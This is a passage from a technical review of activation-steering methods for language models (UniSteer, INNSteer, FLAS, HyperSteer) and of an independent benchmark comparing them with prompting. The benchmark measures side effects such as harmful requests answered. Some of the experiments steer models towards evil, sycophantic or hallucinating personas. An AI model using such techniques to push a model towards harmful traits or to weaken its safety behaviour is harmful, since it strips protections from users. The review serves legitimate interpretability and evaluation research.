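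A later version for the larger Qwen3-8B has 210 million parameters and omits self-attention, so the activations of different tokens no longer exchange information inside the block. Its model card, flas-ai's *FLAS — Qwen3-8B*, claims that it can steer towards "any concept you can describe in words" and that one set of weights handles thousands of unseen concepts. The card gives no scores, and the largest held-out test in the paper covered 500 concepts. The developers trained this version with Qwen's reasoning mode off and offer steering with reasoning on only as an experiment.

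## UniSteer: editing activations with a text-conditioned generative model

*UniSteer*, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ShanghaiTech University released in May 2026, learns a distribution of activations, unlike FLAS, which uses the word "flow" but doesn't learn one. Its network models the activations that the base model produces on text fitting a written description. It steers by moving an activation away from the distribution for one description and towards the distribution for another.

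### Learning what activations look like

Each training example pairs an activation a, recorded at layer ℓ and token position i, with a description c of the text it came from, such as "Be evil." for an evil answer. The velocity network is trained by ordinary flow matching from Gaussian noise to the activation, except that it also receives c, ℓ and i as inputs.

Following the learned velocity from random noise at t = 0 to t = 1 should then produce a vector that resembles a real activation for that description, layer and position. TruthFlow needed each question to reach its own correction, which flow matching does not guarantee. UniSteer starts from random noise, so it has no pairing to preserve, and flow matching's guarantee about whole populations is enough.

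The velocity network is a transformer. A small frozen model turns the description into vectors, which the network reads through cross-attention. As Shi and colleagues define it, the network receives one activation at a time, with its position but not the surrounding tokens. It can learn which activations are typical at, for example, the twelfth token of an evil answer, but not which of them suit a particular sentence. Any information about the sentence that remains in the edited activation has to come from the original activation.

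### Back towards noise, then forward

This is why UniSteer edits an existing activation and does not generate a new one. The user supplies a source description, a target description and an edit strength λ between 0 and 1. The solver starts from the activation at time 1 and follows the velocity backwards under the source description until time τ = 1 − λ. It then switches to the target description and follows the velocity forward to time 1. The end point replaces the activation:

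a′ = F_{τ→1}( F_{1→τ}(a; source); target )

where F is the movement along the flow between two times. If the two descriptions are identical, an exact solver retraces its path and returns a unchanged. A larger λ takes the activation closer to noise, which leaves more of the path for the target description to reshape.

A simple case shows what λ does. Suppose the activations for both descriptions are normal, with a spread of 1 in every direction like the noise, and with means μ_s for the source and μ_t for the target. The two movements then combine into

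a′ = a + (1 − τ/√((1 − τ)² + τ²)) (μ_t − μ_s).

This is additive steering with a difference of means. At λ = 1 the edit adds the whole difference, at λ = 0.5 it adds 29%, and at λ = 0.1 it adds 0.6%. The last two fractions are larger if activations vary less than the noise. UniSteer can improve on a constant shift only where the populations are not normal or differ in spread.

A second setting, the guidance scale w, also controls the strength. During training, Shi and colleagues sometimes replace the description with a blank, so the network also learns a velocity v_∅ for activations in general. In its usual form, this technique (classifier-free guidance) exaggerates the effect of the description:

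v = v_∅ + w(v_c − v_∅)

where v_c is the velocity under description c. With w = 1 the description has its ordinary effect. In the normal case above, guidance is equivalent to aiming at a population whose mean lies w times as far from the general average as the real one. UniSteer's settings differ widely between tests:

| Test | Edit strength λ | Euler steps back | Guidance scales tried |
|---|---|---|---|
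| Persona traits | 0.5 | 15 | 8 to 30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5 | 10 | 5 to 25 |
| AxBench | 0.6 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| Multi-constraint instructions | 0.1 | 1 | 5 to 30 |

If the forward movement uses steps of the same size, an AxBench edit takes 60 steps per token, compared with three for FLAS. Each guided step also requires computing two velocities. Shi and colleagues do not report running times.

### Classifying an activation by reconstructing it

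The same network can label an activation. For each candidate description, UniSteer moves the activation part of the way back to noise and then forward again, conditioning on that description in both directions. The label is the description with the smallest reconstruction error ‖a − ã‖², where ã is the activation after the round trip.

An exact solver would return the activation to its starting point under every description, right or wrong, so all the errors would be zero. The errors UniSteer compares come from the inaccuracy of its Euler steps. The comparison can still work. In the normal-distribution case, the error is always a constant times a − μ_c, where μ_c is the mean for the description, so the smallest error identifies the nearest mean. For example, suppose the activation has one entry, equal to 3, and the solver takes one step of 0.5 each way. A description with mean 4 returns 3.5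 and a description with mean 0 returns 1.5, so the first has the smaller error and is chosen. Finer steps shrink both errors towards zero without changing their order.

Good classification is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the detailed distribution, because the means alone can be enough to classify well. Comparing the flow-matching error under each description, with fresh noise, would test more directly how well each description explains the activation.

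On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, UniSteer labelled 80% of texts correctly with Llama-3.2-1B's activations, 82% with Qwen2.5-1.5B's and 85% with Qwen2.5-7B's. LoReFT was the best baseline for all three models, with 80%, 77% and 77%. UniSteer's training corpus did not include ToxiGen, but it did include other examples labelled for harm.

### Training data and steering results

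The corpus has about 270,000 examples, drawn from AxBench, the persona-trait data, RECAST (a collection of multi-constraint instructions), and several sets of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Shi and colleagues turn every label into a short description and merge multiple requirements into a single description. They train a separate network for each of the three instruction-tuned base models, which have 1, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and edit the activations at the middle layer.

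The baselines are CAA, which adds a difference-of-means vector; RepE, which adds the main direction of variation in contrasting activations; LoReFT; and ODESteer. All use data from the same corpus, but each must be fitted separately for each trait, concept or type of constraint, whereas UniSteer changes only the description. Each cell below gives the scores for the unsteered model, the best baseline and UniSteer, in that order.

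| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona traits (0 to 100) | 19.37 / 67.33 / **72.03** | 4.10 / 54.67 / **77.67** | 5.10 / 80.67 / **81.75** |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 63.95 / **72.50** / 68.01 | 54.40 / **73.90** / 71.37 | 85.91 / 87.71 / **90.80** |
| AxBench, ten concepts (0 to 2) | 0.00 / **0.42** / 0.36 | 0.00 / 0.56 / **0.74** | 0.00 / 0.60 / **0.68** |
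| RECAST, up to 5 constraints (%) | 12.85 / 14.46 / **14.66** | 11.04 / **13.66** / 12.85 | **21.49** / 21.29 / **21.49** |
| RECAST, up to 10 constraints (%) | 5.62 / 5.82 / **6.83** | 5.02 / 5.22 / **6.63** | 10.44 / 11.45 / **13.05** |

The persona test steers the models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 questions per trait and ten answers to each. An AI judge scores how strongly the answers show the trait, and the average includes only answers with a coherence score above 40 out of 100. UniSteer leads on all three models, but its lead over CAA on the 7B model is only one point. Because the average excludes incoherent answers, a method could still score well if half its output were garbled, and the results table doesn't include how many answers each method lost.

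TruthfulQA is the clearest test of transfer, because none of its questions were in the corpus. UniSteer improves every model but beats the best baseline only on Qwen2.5-7B, by 3.1 points. That is less than 4.8 points, the smallest difference Sun estimated a test of all 817 questions could reliably detect. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, UniSteer's 17-point gain over the unsteered model exceeds that threshold, but LoReFT gains more.

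The AxBench subset has ten concepts with ten instructions each. If UniSteer's scores vary between concepts as much as those of FLAS, their average has a standard error of about 0.07. In that case, the lead of 0.18 on Qwen2.5-1.5B is probably real, but the other two differences could come from the choice of concepts.

RECAST counts an answer as successful only if it meets every constraint that a program can check. The prompts already list the constraints, so steering is used on top of ordinary prompting here, and it helps little. The scores correspond to 498 prompts, and UniSteer succeeds on zero to 13 more of them than the unsteered model. Shi and colleagues tried six guidance scales for each of these scores. They selected the strengths of three baselines on a validation split but mention no such split for UniSteer, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several noisy results.

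To see where the edits act, they also compared UniSteer's shift at each token with a difference-of-means direction for constraints on how an answer must begin. The two were more similar at the start of the answer than in the middle or at the end. UniSteer therefore does not apply the same shift everywhere, but the network receives the token's position as an input and could learn this pattern from that alone. The obvious control would be a fixed vector added only to the first few tokens.

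### Which descriptions are new?

Three of the five test collections also supplied training data, although Shi and colleagues present the experiments as a test of generalization across written descriptions. The persona traits in the tests were also training descriptions, and the RECAST tests use the same kinds of constraint as the RECAST training data. For AxBench, Shi and colleagues trained mainly on a set of 500 concepts and do not say whether the ten test concepts were among them. They designed the training corpus to "cover all attribute families that may appear in the evaluation benchmarks".

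TruthfulQA and ToxiGen bring new questions and texts, but the corpus already covers the broad themes of truthfulness and harm through its examples of hallucination and harmful requests. The results suggest that one network can steer towards many familiar goals on new prompts. They do not show that it can follow an unfamiliar description. HyperSteer and FLAS tested this ability with 500 and 100 held-out concepts, respectively. Shi and colleagues also did not compare UniSteer with a prompt asking for the trait or concept, although the target is already written in words.

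### Do the edited activations stay realistic?

Additive steering can turn an activation into one unlike any the base model produces on its own. Later layers were trained only on activations from earlier layers, so they may handle the edited one badly, and the text may become less fluent. A model of real activations could help by moving the edited activation closer to real ones.

Results in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) support this reasoning. The paper compares two ways of moving a language model's next-token predictions from one probability distribution to another. Steering along a straight vector between two average activations led to predictions outside the intended family of distributions, while steering along a curve fitted through the activations kept the predictions much closer to the target.

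The most direct evidence is in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). Luo, Feng and colleagues trained flow-matching networks on a billion activations from Llama models, without text descriptions. To repair a steered activation, they mixed it half and half with random noise and had the network remove the noise in 20 steps. The repair made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. With a vector for an "evil" persona, for example, text steered at strength 3 with the repair was as fluent as text steered at strength 2 without it.

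Luo and colleagues also directly measured how realistic the generated activations were. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the Fréchet distance (the formula behind FID) between generated and real activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real ones. Replacing real activations with noised and repaired versions raised Llama's next-word loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

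Shi and colleagues report no measurement of this kind for UniSteer. Their evidence on realism is indirect and comes from the fluency mark in the AxBench score and the coherence filter in the persona test. The guidance scales also give reason to doubt that the edited activations are realistic. Flow matching should produce realistic end points with the velocity it was trained to predict (w = 1), but UniSteer used scales of at least 5, and of 50 or more on AxBench. In the simplified normal case, the target mean at a scale of 50 is 50 times as far out as the real one. The actual network may behave differently, but it wasn't trained on such exaggerated velocities. Measuring the Fréchet distance between edited activations and real ones from matching text, at several guidance scales, would show whether the edits stay within the learned distribution.

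An edited activation can be realistic in this statistical sense even if no prompt could produce it exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, additive steering almost surely produces activations that no real prompt can, because prompts produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. The proof covers only exact matches, so a steered activation might still lie very close to a natural one.

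### Invertible maps: steering in a transformed space

UniSteer's journey towards noise and back is one way to edit an activation in a different space. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, learn the change of space directly. Their method, INNSteer, trains a small invertible neural network φ, meaning a network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. The network maps activations into a latent space where examples with and without a behaviour are easier to control with a straight shift. At run time, the method maps an activation into that space, adds a fixed vector u with strength α, and maps the result back:

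h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αu).

If φ is linear, h′ = h + αφ⁻¹(u), which is additive steering. If φ is nonlinear, the same latent shift becomes a different edit at each activation. For small α,

h′ ≈ h + αJ(h)⁻¹u,

where J(h) is the matrix of φ's derivatives at h.

Suppose a behaviour's states lie along the curve y = x² in two dimensions. The map φ(x, y) = (x, y − x²) flattens the curve into a straight line, and its inverse adds x² back. A latent shift of (1, 0) then moves the activation (0, 0) to (1, 1), and (1, 1) to (2, 4). The same shift produces different edits, (1, 1) and (1, 3), but both keep the activation on the curve. KANSteer also follows a curve, but it needs examples of ordered states along it, whereas INNSteer needs only examples that differ in behaviour.

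With an exactly invertible map, the activation returns unchanged at α = 0, so the change of space does no damage by itself. UniSteer has this property only in theory, because its Euler steps leave an error on every round trip, the same error its classifier uses. Invertibility alone doesn't keep an edit realistic, because a large enough shift in the latent space can land where no real activation maps. A large additive shift in the original space can also produce unrealistic activations.

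Nguyen and Le report that INNSteer steered language models of several families and sizes better than linear, transport-based and nonlinear baselines on behavioural traits and safety benchmarks, while largely preserving fluency. A linear φ trained on the same examples would be the natural control for measuring how much the curved map helps. Unlike UniSteer, which uses a written description, INNSteer takes its goal from labelled examples, so its results are not evidence of how well steering works on unfamiliar instructions.

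## An independent comparison of 23 steering methods

The groups that built HyperSteer, FLAS and ODESteer also ran the tests in which those systems did well, and they compared HyperSteer and FLAS mostly with scores copied from earlier papers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which Haotian Yang, Huikang Jiang and colleagues at Peking University released in October 2026, tests all three under one protocol. Their test suite, SteerScope, covers 19 activation methods and four baselines (two kinds of prompting, LoRA and SFT). It also measures damage that AxBench does not measure, such as wrong answers to exam questions.

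The base models are again Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 AxBench-style concepts. For each concept, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, each pair having one answer with the concept and one without. All single-layer methods edit layer 20. As a control, Yang and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from randomly shuffled labels. They list UniSteer, FlowSteer and INNSteer in their catalogue but did not test them.

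### Fifteen metrics and a trade-off curve

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Effect | how strongly the answer expresses the concept |
| Writing and instructions | fluency; relevance to the instruction; IFEval (instructions that a program can check) |
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU; SuperGLUE (language understanding); easy problems from MATH |
| Safety and reliability | harmful requests answered; harmless requests refused; social bias when the text settles the answer; social bias when it does not; TruthfulQA |
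| Properties of the method | effect retained in other languages; effect retained with less training data; variation between training samples |

GPT-4o mini scores concept expression, relevance and fluency, as in AxBench. Tests that need less compute use all 500 concepts, while the more compute-intensive ones use a fixed set of 50.

The middle three groups contain eleven side-effect metrics, which Yang and colleagues combine into one number. If x_j(0) is the unsteered model's score on metric j, x_j(α) its score at steering strength α, and s_j the metric's range, the combined side effect is

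D(α) = (1/11) Σ (x_j(0) − x_j(α)) / s_j

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. A loss of 0.2 on a mark from 0 to 2 counts as 0.1, the same as a ten-point drop in MMLU accuracy. A value of 0.12 means that the eleven metrics fell by 12% of their ranges on average.

Each strength gives a method one point on a graph of concept expression against D. Joining the points gives a trade-off curve, so a method can't look good just because someone picked a favorable strength. Prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and SFT have no strength setting here, so each has a single point.

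For the tests of language and training data, Yang and colleagues fix one strength per method, the one with the highest average AxBench score over all the concepts. They choose it on the same English prompts they use to score the methods, which they concede is slightly optimistic. This favours steering over prompting, because they choose among 14 strengths for most activation methods and five for FLAS, while prompting has no strength to choose.

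Using a single strength for all concepts is also stricter than AxBench's rule, which tunes the strength for each concept. This matters most for fixed vectors whose best strength differs between concepts. HyperSteer sets the length of each vector, and its best multiplier was 1.0 on both models.

### No activation method beat prompting outright

Several activation methods expressed concepts more strongly than prompting, but on both models, every method that did so also had a larger combined side effect. Prompting is therefore one of the best compromises, but someone who cares more about a strong effect than about side effects might still choose steering.

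The result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method had both a stronger effect and a smaller combined side effect than prompting. With all weightings equally likely, this happened in 0.17% of draws on the 2B model and 0.08% on the 9B model. When they favoured weightings that put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, it happened in 11% and 8% of draws. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method with a stronger effect and smaller side effects than prompting.

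A-PSR is the best example of the side effects that AxBench leaves out. It learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations at every layer, and it beats prompting on the AxBench score on both the 2B and 9B models. At its chosen steering strength, its combined side effect was 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model.

The AxBench score includes only two of the eleven side effects, relevance and fluency. On the 9B model, A-PSR lost 0.20 in relevance and 0.10 in fluency, or 0.15 in total after dividing each by its range of 2. Its combined side effect of 0.12 implies a total of 1.32 across all eleven metrics, so the other nine account for about 1.17, an average loss of 0.13 each. The calculation is rough because the relevance and fluency figures come from a smaller set of concepts, but by this estimate most of A-PSR's damage is on metrics that AxBench leaves out.

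Two features of the combined number could distort the comparison in opposite directions. Five of the eleven metrics come from multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probabilities of the listed answers. A prompt that asks for extra content about a concept may do little harm there because the model writes no text, which may make prompting look better than it is. The combined number also understates the harm from strong steering, because a badly damaged model can improve on some metrics: nonsense doesn't answer a harmful request, and random choices show no consistent bias.

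SteerScope's methods and metrics are not the only ones that show this kind of damage. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five common steering methods from nine safety perspectives and also found that changing one behaviour substantially changed others. The effects followed no clear pattern and depended on the method, the model and the behaviour.

On the 2B model, a small push towards certain concepts raised accuracy even on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark, and reversing the push removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are entangled with the skills being tested. If any small disturbance helped, the reversed push should have helped too.

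### HyperSteer, FLAS and ODESteer under the same conditions

The appendices give the component scores for 50 concepts that concern ordinary text, with 20 English prompts per concept. The table shows the change from the unsteered model at each method's chosen strength. "Overall" is the change in the AxBench score.

| Method | 2B: concept | 2B: relevance | 2B: fluency | 2B: overall | 9B: concept | 9B: relevance | 9B: fluency | 9B: overall |
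|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.84 | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +1.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +0.95 | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +1.18 |
| LoReFT | +1.21 | −0.42 | −0.04 | +0.88 | +1.23 | −0.39 | −0.13 | +0.92 |
| LoRA | +1.08 | −0.30 | −0.03 | +0.80 | +0.82 | −0.19 | −0.11 | +0.69 |
| RePS | +0.92 | −0.48 | −0.17 | +0.63 | +1.39 | −0.66 | −0.14 | +0.88 |
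| FLAS | +1.06 | −0.67 | −0.15 | +0.62 | +1.15 | −0.41 | −0.18 | +0.85 |
| HyperSteer | +0.79 | −0.34 | −0.16 | +0.58 | +1.25 | −0.44 | −0.09 | +0.91 |
| DiffMean | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.22 | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 | +0.35 |
| ODESteer, one step | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.33 | +0.03 | +0.11 | −0.22 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| ODESteer | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

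FLAS on the 2B model and HyperSteer on the 9B model express concepts more strongly than prompting does, but their answers lose much more relevance to the question. FLAS loses six times as much as prompting, and HyperSteer more than ten times as much. FLAS's overall gain of 0.62 is also far below the 1.03 that Jin and colleagues reported for familiar concepts. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a gain over the unsteered model and the second is a score. They are roughly comparable, though, because an unsteered model rarely shows the concept and so scores close to zero.

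RePS trains one fixed vector per concept, so it is the most useful baseline for judging whether the extra expressivity of FLAS and HyperSteer helps. On the 2B model, the overall gain is 0.63 for RePS, 0.62 for FLAS and 0.58 for HyperSteer. On the 9B model, it is 0.88, 0.85 and 0.91 respectively. With 50 concepts, differences this small could easily be noise, so FLAS and HyperSteer gained nothing measurable from adapting to the prompt or the token on concepts seen in training. Their remaining advantage over RePS is that each uses one network for all the concepts.

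A-PSR and LoReFT, which do clearly better than these, edit several layers. A version of PSR confined to layer 20 gained 0.32 on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model, compared with 0.95 and 1.18 for the all-layer version. Part of the gap between the networks and the best methods may therefore come from the number of layers edited.

ODESteer barely steers. Its concept gain is about 0.05 on both models, and on the 9B model its overall gain of 0.04 is nearly the same as the shuffled-label vector's. Zhao and colleagues had tested it on broad goals such as truthfulness and low toxicity, and 144 labelled examples may be too few for a narrow concept. Yang and colleagues fit a classifier with 8,000 polynomial features to those examples, which could easily overfit.

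The one-step version uses the same score but makes a single update instead of ten, a control that Zhao and colleagues' experiments lacked. It expressed concepts slightly more than the ten-step version and lost about twice as much fluency. This is only weak evidence that smaller steps do less harm, because the strengths chosen for the two versions differ. The comparison can't show whether the extra steps improve steering, because neither version steers to any useful degree.

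### Prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish

To test the methods on unfamiliar input, Yang and colleagues translated the same 20 instructions into four other languages and kept the concepts and steering strengths unchanged. They measured how much of the English gain in the AxBench score remained in each language. They compared each steered model with the unsteered one in the same language, so a model that already writes worse Korean than English is not penalised for it.

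The table shows the three components on the 2B model, first for English and then averaged over the other languages. The last two columns give the share of the overall gain that remained.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Share kept, 2B | Share kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
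| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 → 1.09 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

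HyperSteer and FLAS both keep about half of their gain on the 2B model, but they lose the rest in different ways. HyperSteer expresses the concept as strongly as in English, but its relevance loss doubles and its fluency loss nearly triples. RePS and DiffMean show the same pattern, as expected for fixed vectors, which don't change with the language of the prompt. HyperSteer should behave much like a fixed vector here too, since Sun and colleagues found that the prompt changes the direction of its vectors only moderately.

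With FLAS, concept gain drops by more than half and relevance improves slightly, as it would if the steering were weaker. FLAS computes each shift from the current activation, and activations from Korean or Chinese text are probably unlike most of those in its training data. A velocity field can give almost any output in regions where it has no training data.

A-PSR, which adapts its strength to each token, and LoRA, which changes how the model processes every token, are also input-dependent, yet both kept their full concept gain. FLAS also did much better on the 9B model, where its concept gain fell only from 1.15 to 1.01. Yang and colleagues' rule chose a flow time of T = 2.5 on the 2B model, which is beyond FLAS's training range, and T = 2 on the 9B model. Rerunning the language test on the 2B model at T = 2 would show whether exceeding the training range matters.

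The share retained is a ratio, so a weak method can look robust. On the 9B model, DiffMean kept 88% and FLAS 70%, but FLAS gained about twice as much in the other languages (0.60 against 0.30). A linear probe had the highest share on that model, 123%, but its English gain was only 0.21.

### How many examples each method needs

Yang and colleagues also retrained the methods with 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled examples per concept instead of 144. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept relatively more of their effect with only a few examples, while FLAS, A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples.

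In a separate experiment on how much the choice of examples matters, Yang and colleagues trained on five random samples of 24 examples per concept and reported exact average scores. Each percentage below is a method's gain in that experiment divided by its full-data gain in the English test above.

| Method | 2B: gain with 24 examples | Share of full gain | 9B: gain with 24 examples | Share of full gain |
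|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 93% | 1.06 | 103% |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 66% | 0.91 | 78% |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 61% | 0.59 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 49% | 0.09 | 14% |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 43% | 0.71 | 78% |
| RePS | 0.20 | 32% | 0.58 | 66% |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 9% | 0.17 | 20% |
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 12% | 0.21 | 60% |

The percentages are approximate because the two experiments use different concepts and decoding methods. Prompting gives an idea of the error because it uses no training examples, so its share should be 100%, but it comes out at 93% and 103%.

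FLAS loses nearly all of its effect on the 2B model and four-fifths of it on the 9B model. HyperSteer keeps 78% of its effect on the 9B model but less than half on the 2B model, so its advantage with little data depends on the base model. A-PSR also keeps 78% on the 9B model, so it probably falls behind only with the smallest training sets.

The test may be unfair to FLAS because each method keeps the strength chosen with full data, and a network trained on less data may need stronger steering. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on only 500 or 1,862 concepts, raising T substantially strengthened the concept in the text. Choosing T again for each training size might recover some of the lost performance.

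How to interpret HyperSteer's result depends on what Yang and colleagues mean by calling its hypernetwork "pretrained". They most likely mean that its layers start from Gemma's weights, as in Sun and colleagues' version. If it had already been trained on AxBench concepts, good scores with few examples would be unsurprising.

### A small training set for the two networks

Yang and colleagues trained every method except SFT on the same 500 concepts. This is reasonable for methods that learn each concept separately, but HyperSteer and FLAS share one network across concepts, and their developers trained them on about 16,000. SteerScope's networks therefore had about one thirty-second as many training concepts as usual.

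It is uncertain how much this lowered the networks' scores, because SteerScope tests only concepts that they saw in training. The developers found that scores rose with the number of training concepts, but they measured this on held-out concepts, where variety should matter most. A larger set would probably help somewhat on SteerScope too, since HyperSteer needed less computation per training concept as its set grew.

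The training recipes changed too. SteerScope's hypernetwork has only four layers, but its depth is unlikely to explain much, since a four-layer network scored nearly as well as a 20-layer one on familiar concepts in Sun and colleagues' small ablation.

The change could matter more for FLAS. Its training set has 36,000 examples, with 72 positive answers for each of 500 concepts. SteerScope allows up to 80,000 updates of 32 examples, or 71 passes through that set. Under the same limit, Jin and colleagues made little more than two passes through their training set, and they kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. Yang and colleagues do not mention selecting weights this way. If they ran all the updates, FLAS may have memorised its training answers, which would fit its poor results in other languages and its need for many examples.

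A fair test of the networks would train them on the 16,000 concepts and compare them with prompting on concepts that none of the methods had seen. It would have to exclude per-concept methods such as RePS. SteerScope's code is public, so the developers could run this test. As of early October 2026, none of the three groups appears to have published a reply.

Other limits affect all the methods. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model, and a method may work better at a different layer. Both models belong to one family from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models. The confidence intervals account for the choice of concepts but not for randomness in training, since most methods were trained only once per setting.

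The judge is also imperfect. When Wu and colleagues checked it for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their ratings correlated with one another's at 0.57. The judge is about as reliable as one person, but people often disagree about whether a concept is present.

GPT-4o mini may have given HyperSteer and FLAS higher scores in earlier tests because they were trained on its own answers. SteerScope avoids this problem by using a judge from a different family than DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote both the training answers and the prompts for the prompting baseline. Both networks scored below prompting on both models. This is consistent with a bias in the earlier scores, but the smaller training set and altered recipes could also explain the drop.

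## Is a trained steering network a form of fine-tuning?

HyperSteer and FLAS leave the base model's weights frozen, and both papers present this as the difference between steering and fine-tuning. But LoRA also freezes those weights, and it counts as fine-tuning. Whether a steering network does too depends on whether we define fine-tuning by how the network is trained, by what the edited model can compute, or by whether the result works beyond the concepts used in training.

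### How the networks learn

Fine-tuning normally compares a model's predictions with a desired answer and sends the error back through the model to adjust its trainable weights. HyperSteer and FLAS are both trained this way. Both also start from the base model's weights. HyperSteer's hypernetwork begins as a copy of Gemma, and FLAS's FlowBlock begins with the weights of a Gemma layer. After training, HyperSteer contains a fine-tuned Gemma that outputs a vector instead of text.

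But the description also fits a single fixed vector trained on next-word loss, and it leaves out some large networks. TruthFlow, which has 110 million parameters, learns from recorded activations without gradients through the base model. L2S, K-Steering and UniSteer are trained the same way. We therefore can't judge how expressive an edit is from how it was trained. The training method still matters, because labelled answers can add information that the base model lacks.

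The success of a steering network doesn't show that the behaviour was already in the base model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a small MLP f to correct activations, h + f(h), so that applying the model's output layer to them would give the right next word. For prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", Gemma-2-2B itself gave the right answer 60% of the time. Applying the output layer directly to its intermediate activations gave at most 28%, and applying it to the corrected activations gave 100%. Billa concludes that the activations already hold the answer in a nonlinear form. But the MLP did better than the model that produced the activations, so it may have learned some of the answers from its labelled prompts. A steering network has the same form and learns from the same kind of label, so it could also learn the behaviour during training.

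### What the edited model can compute

The algebra is simplest at the point where a layer writes to the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, write

h = x + Wm + b

where x is what the stream held before, m is the layer's internal vector, W is its output matrix, and b is a bias (zero in many models). Additive steering gives

h + αv = x + Wm + (b + αv).

This is exactly the original layer with a different bias.

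Now let the edit depend linearly on the activation and move it along only k directions:

h′ = h + U(Vᵀh + c)

where U and V are matrices with k columns. Substituting h = x + Wm, with b = 0, gives

h′ = x + (W + UVᵀW)m + UVᵀx + Uc.

The term Uc is a bias. The matrix W + UVᵀW has the form of a LoRA update, W + BA, with B = U and A = VᵀW, though A can be chosen freely in LoRA and must equal VᵀW in the edit. The remaining term, UVᵀx, changes what earlier layers wrote. No update to this layer's output matrix W can do that, because x never passes through W.

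A nonlinear edit,

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h),

is an adapter layer. Houlsby and colleagues introduced adapters of this kind in 2019, inserting small trainable layers into a frozen transformer. In 2024 the researchers who later built AxBench proposed representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, which trains low-rank linear edits to activations on ordinary fine-tuning data. LoReFT is one version of it. As the name admits, the line between steering and fine-tuning was already thin before anyone trained a hypernetwork.

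FLAS is also an inserted layer. Its velocity is the FlowBlock's output F(h) minus its input, so each Euler step is

h ← h + (T/N)(F(h) − h) = (1 − T/N)h + (T/N)F(h).

With N = 3 and T = 3, the update reduces to h ← F(h), so the three steps act like three ordinary transformer layers. At the default T = 2, each step keeps a third of the old activation and adds two-thirds of the block's output. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so with FLAS it computes what a 29-layer transformer could compute if three of its layers shared weights and also took a written concept as input.

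HyperSteer is much larger but more restricted. For a given prompt, its hypernetwork can influence the base model only by adding one vector of 2,304 numbers, the same for every token, which acts as a new bias.

### Where weight updates and steering differ

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two kinds of change inside the gated MLP that most current models use:

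MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h).

When the changes are small and only the largest terms are kept, shifting the input by Δh adds W_gΔh and W_uΔh inside the MLP's two branches. Updating the weights adds (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h in the same places. The weight update also adds one more term, (ΔW_d)m, which an edit after the MLP can supply.

Steering matches weight updates less closely than Adila and colleagues suggest. The hidden layer of a gated MLP is normally several times wider than the residual stream, so W_gΔh can take only a small part of the values that (ΔW_g)h can. The same Δh also has to fit both branches of the MLP. Steering can therefore imitate some weight updates closely, but not all of them. Adila and colleagues also caution that their result may not hold for large changes.

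They give a simple example of a function that neither method can reach alone. Suppose a block computes x + ReLU(x), so that an input of −1 gives −1 and an input of 1 gives 2. Changing the weight on the ReLU alters the second output and leaves the first one alone. A linear edit after the block multiplies both outputs by the same factor. To get −3 and 2, the block would have to compute 3x − ReLU(x), which takes both changes together. (A nonlinear edit could do it alone in this example, since it can treat −1 and 2 differently.)

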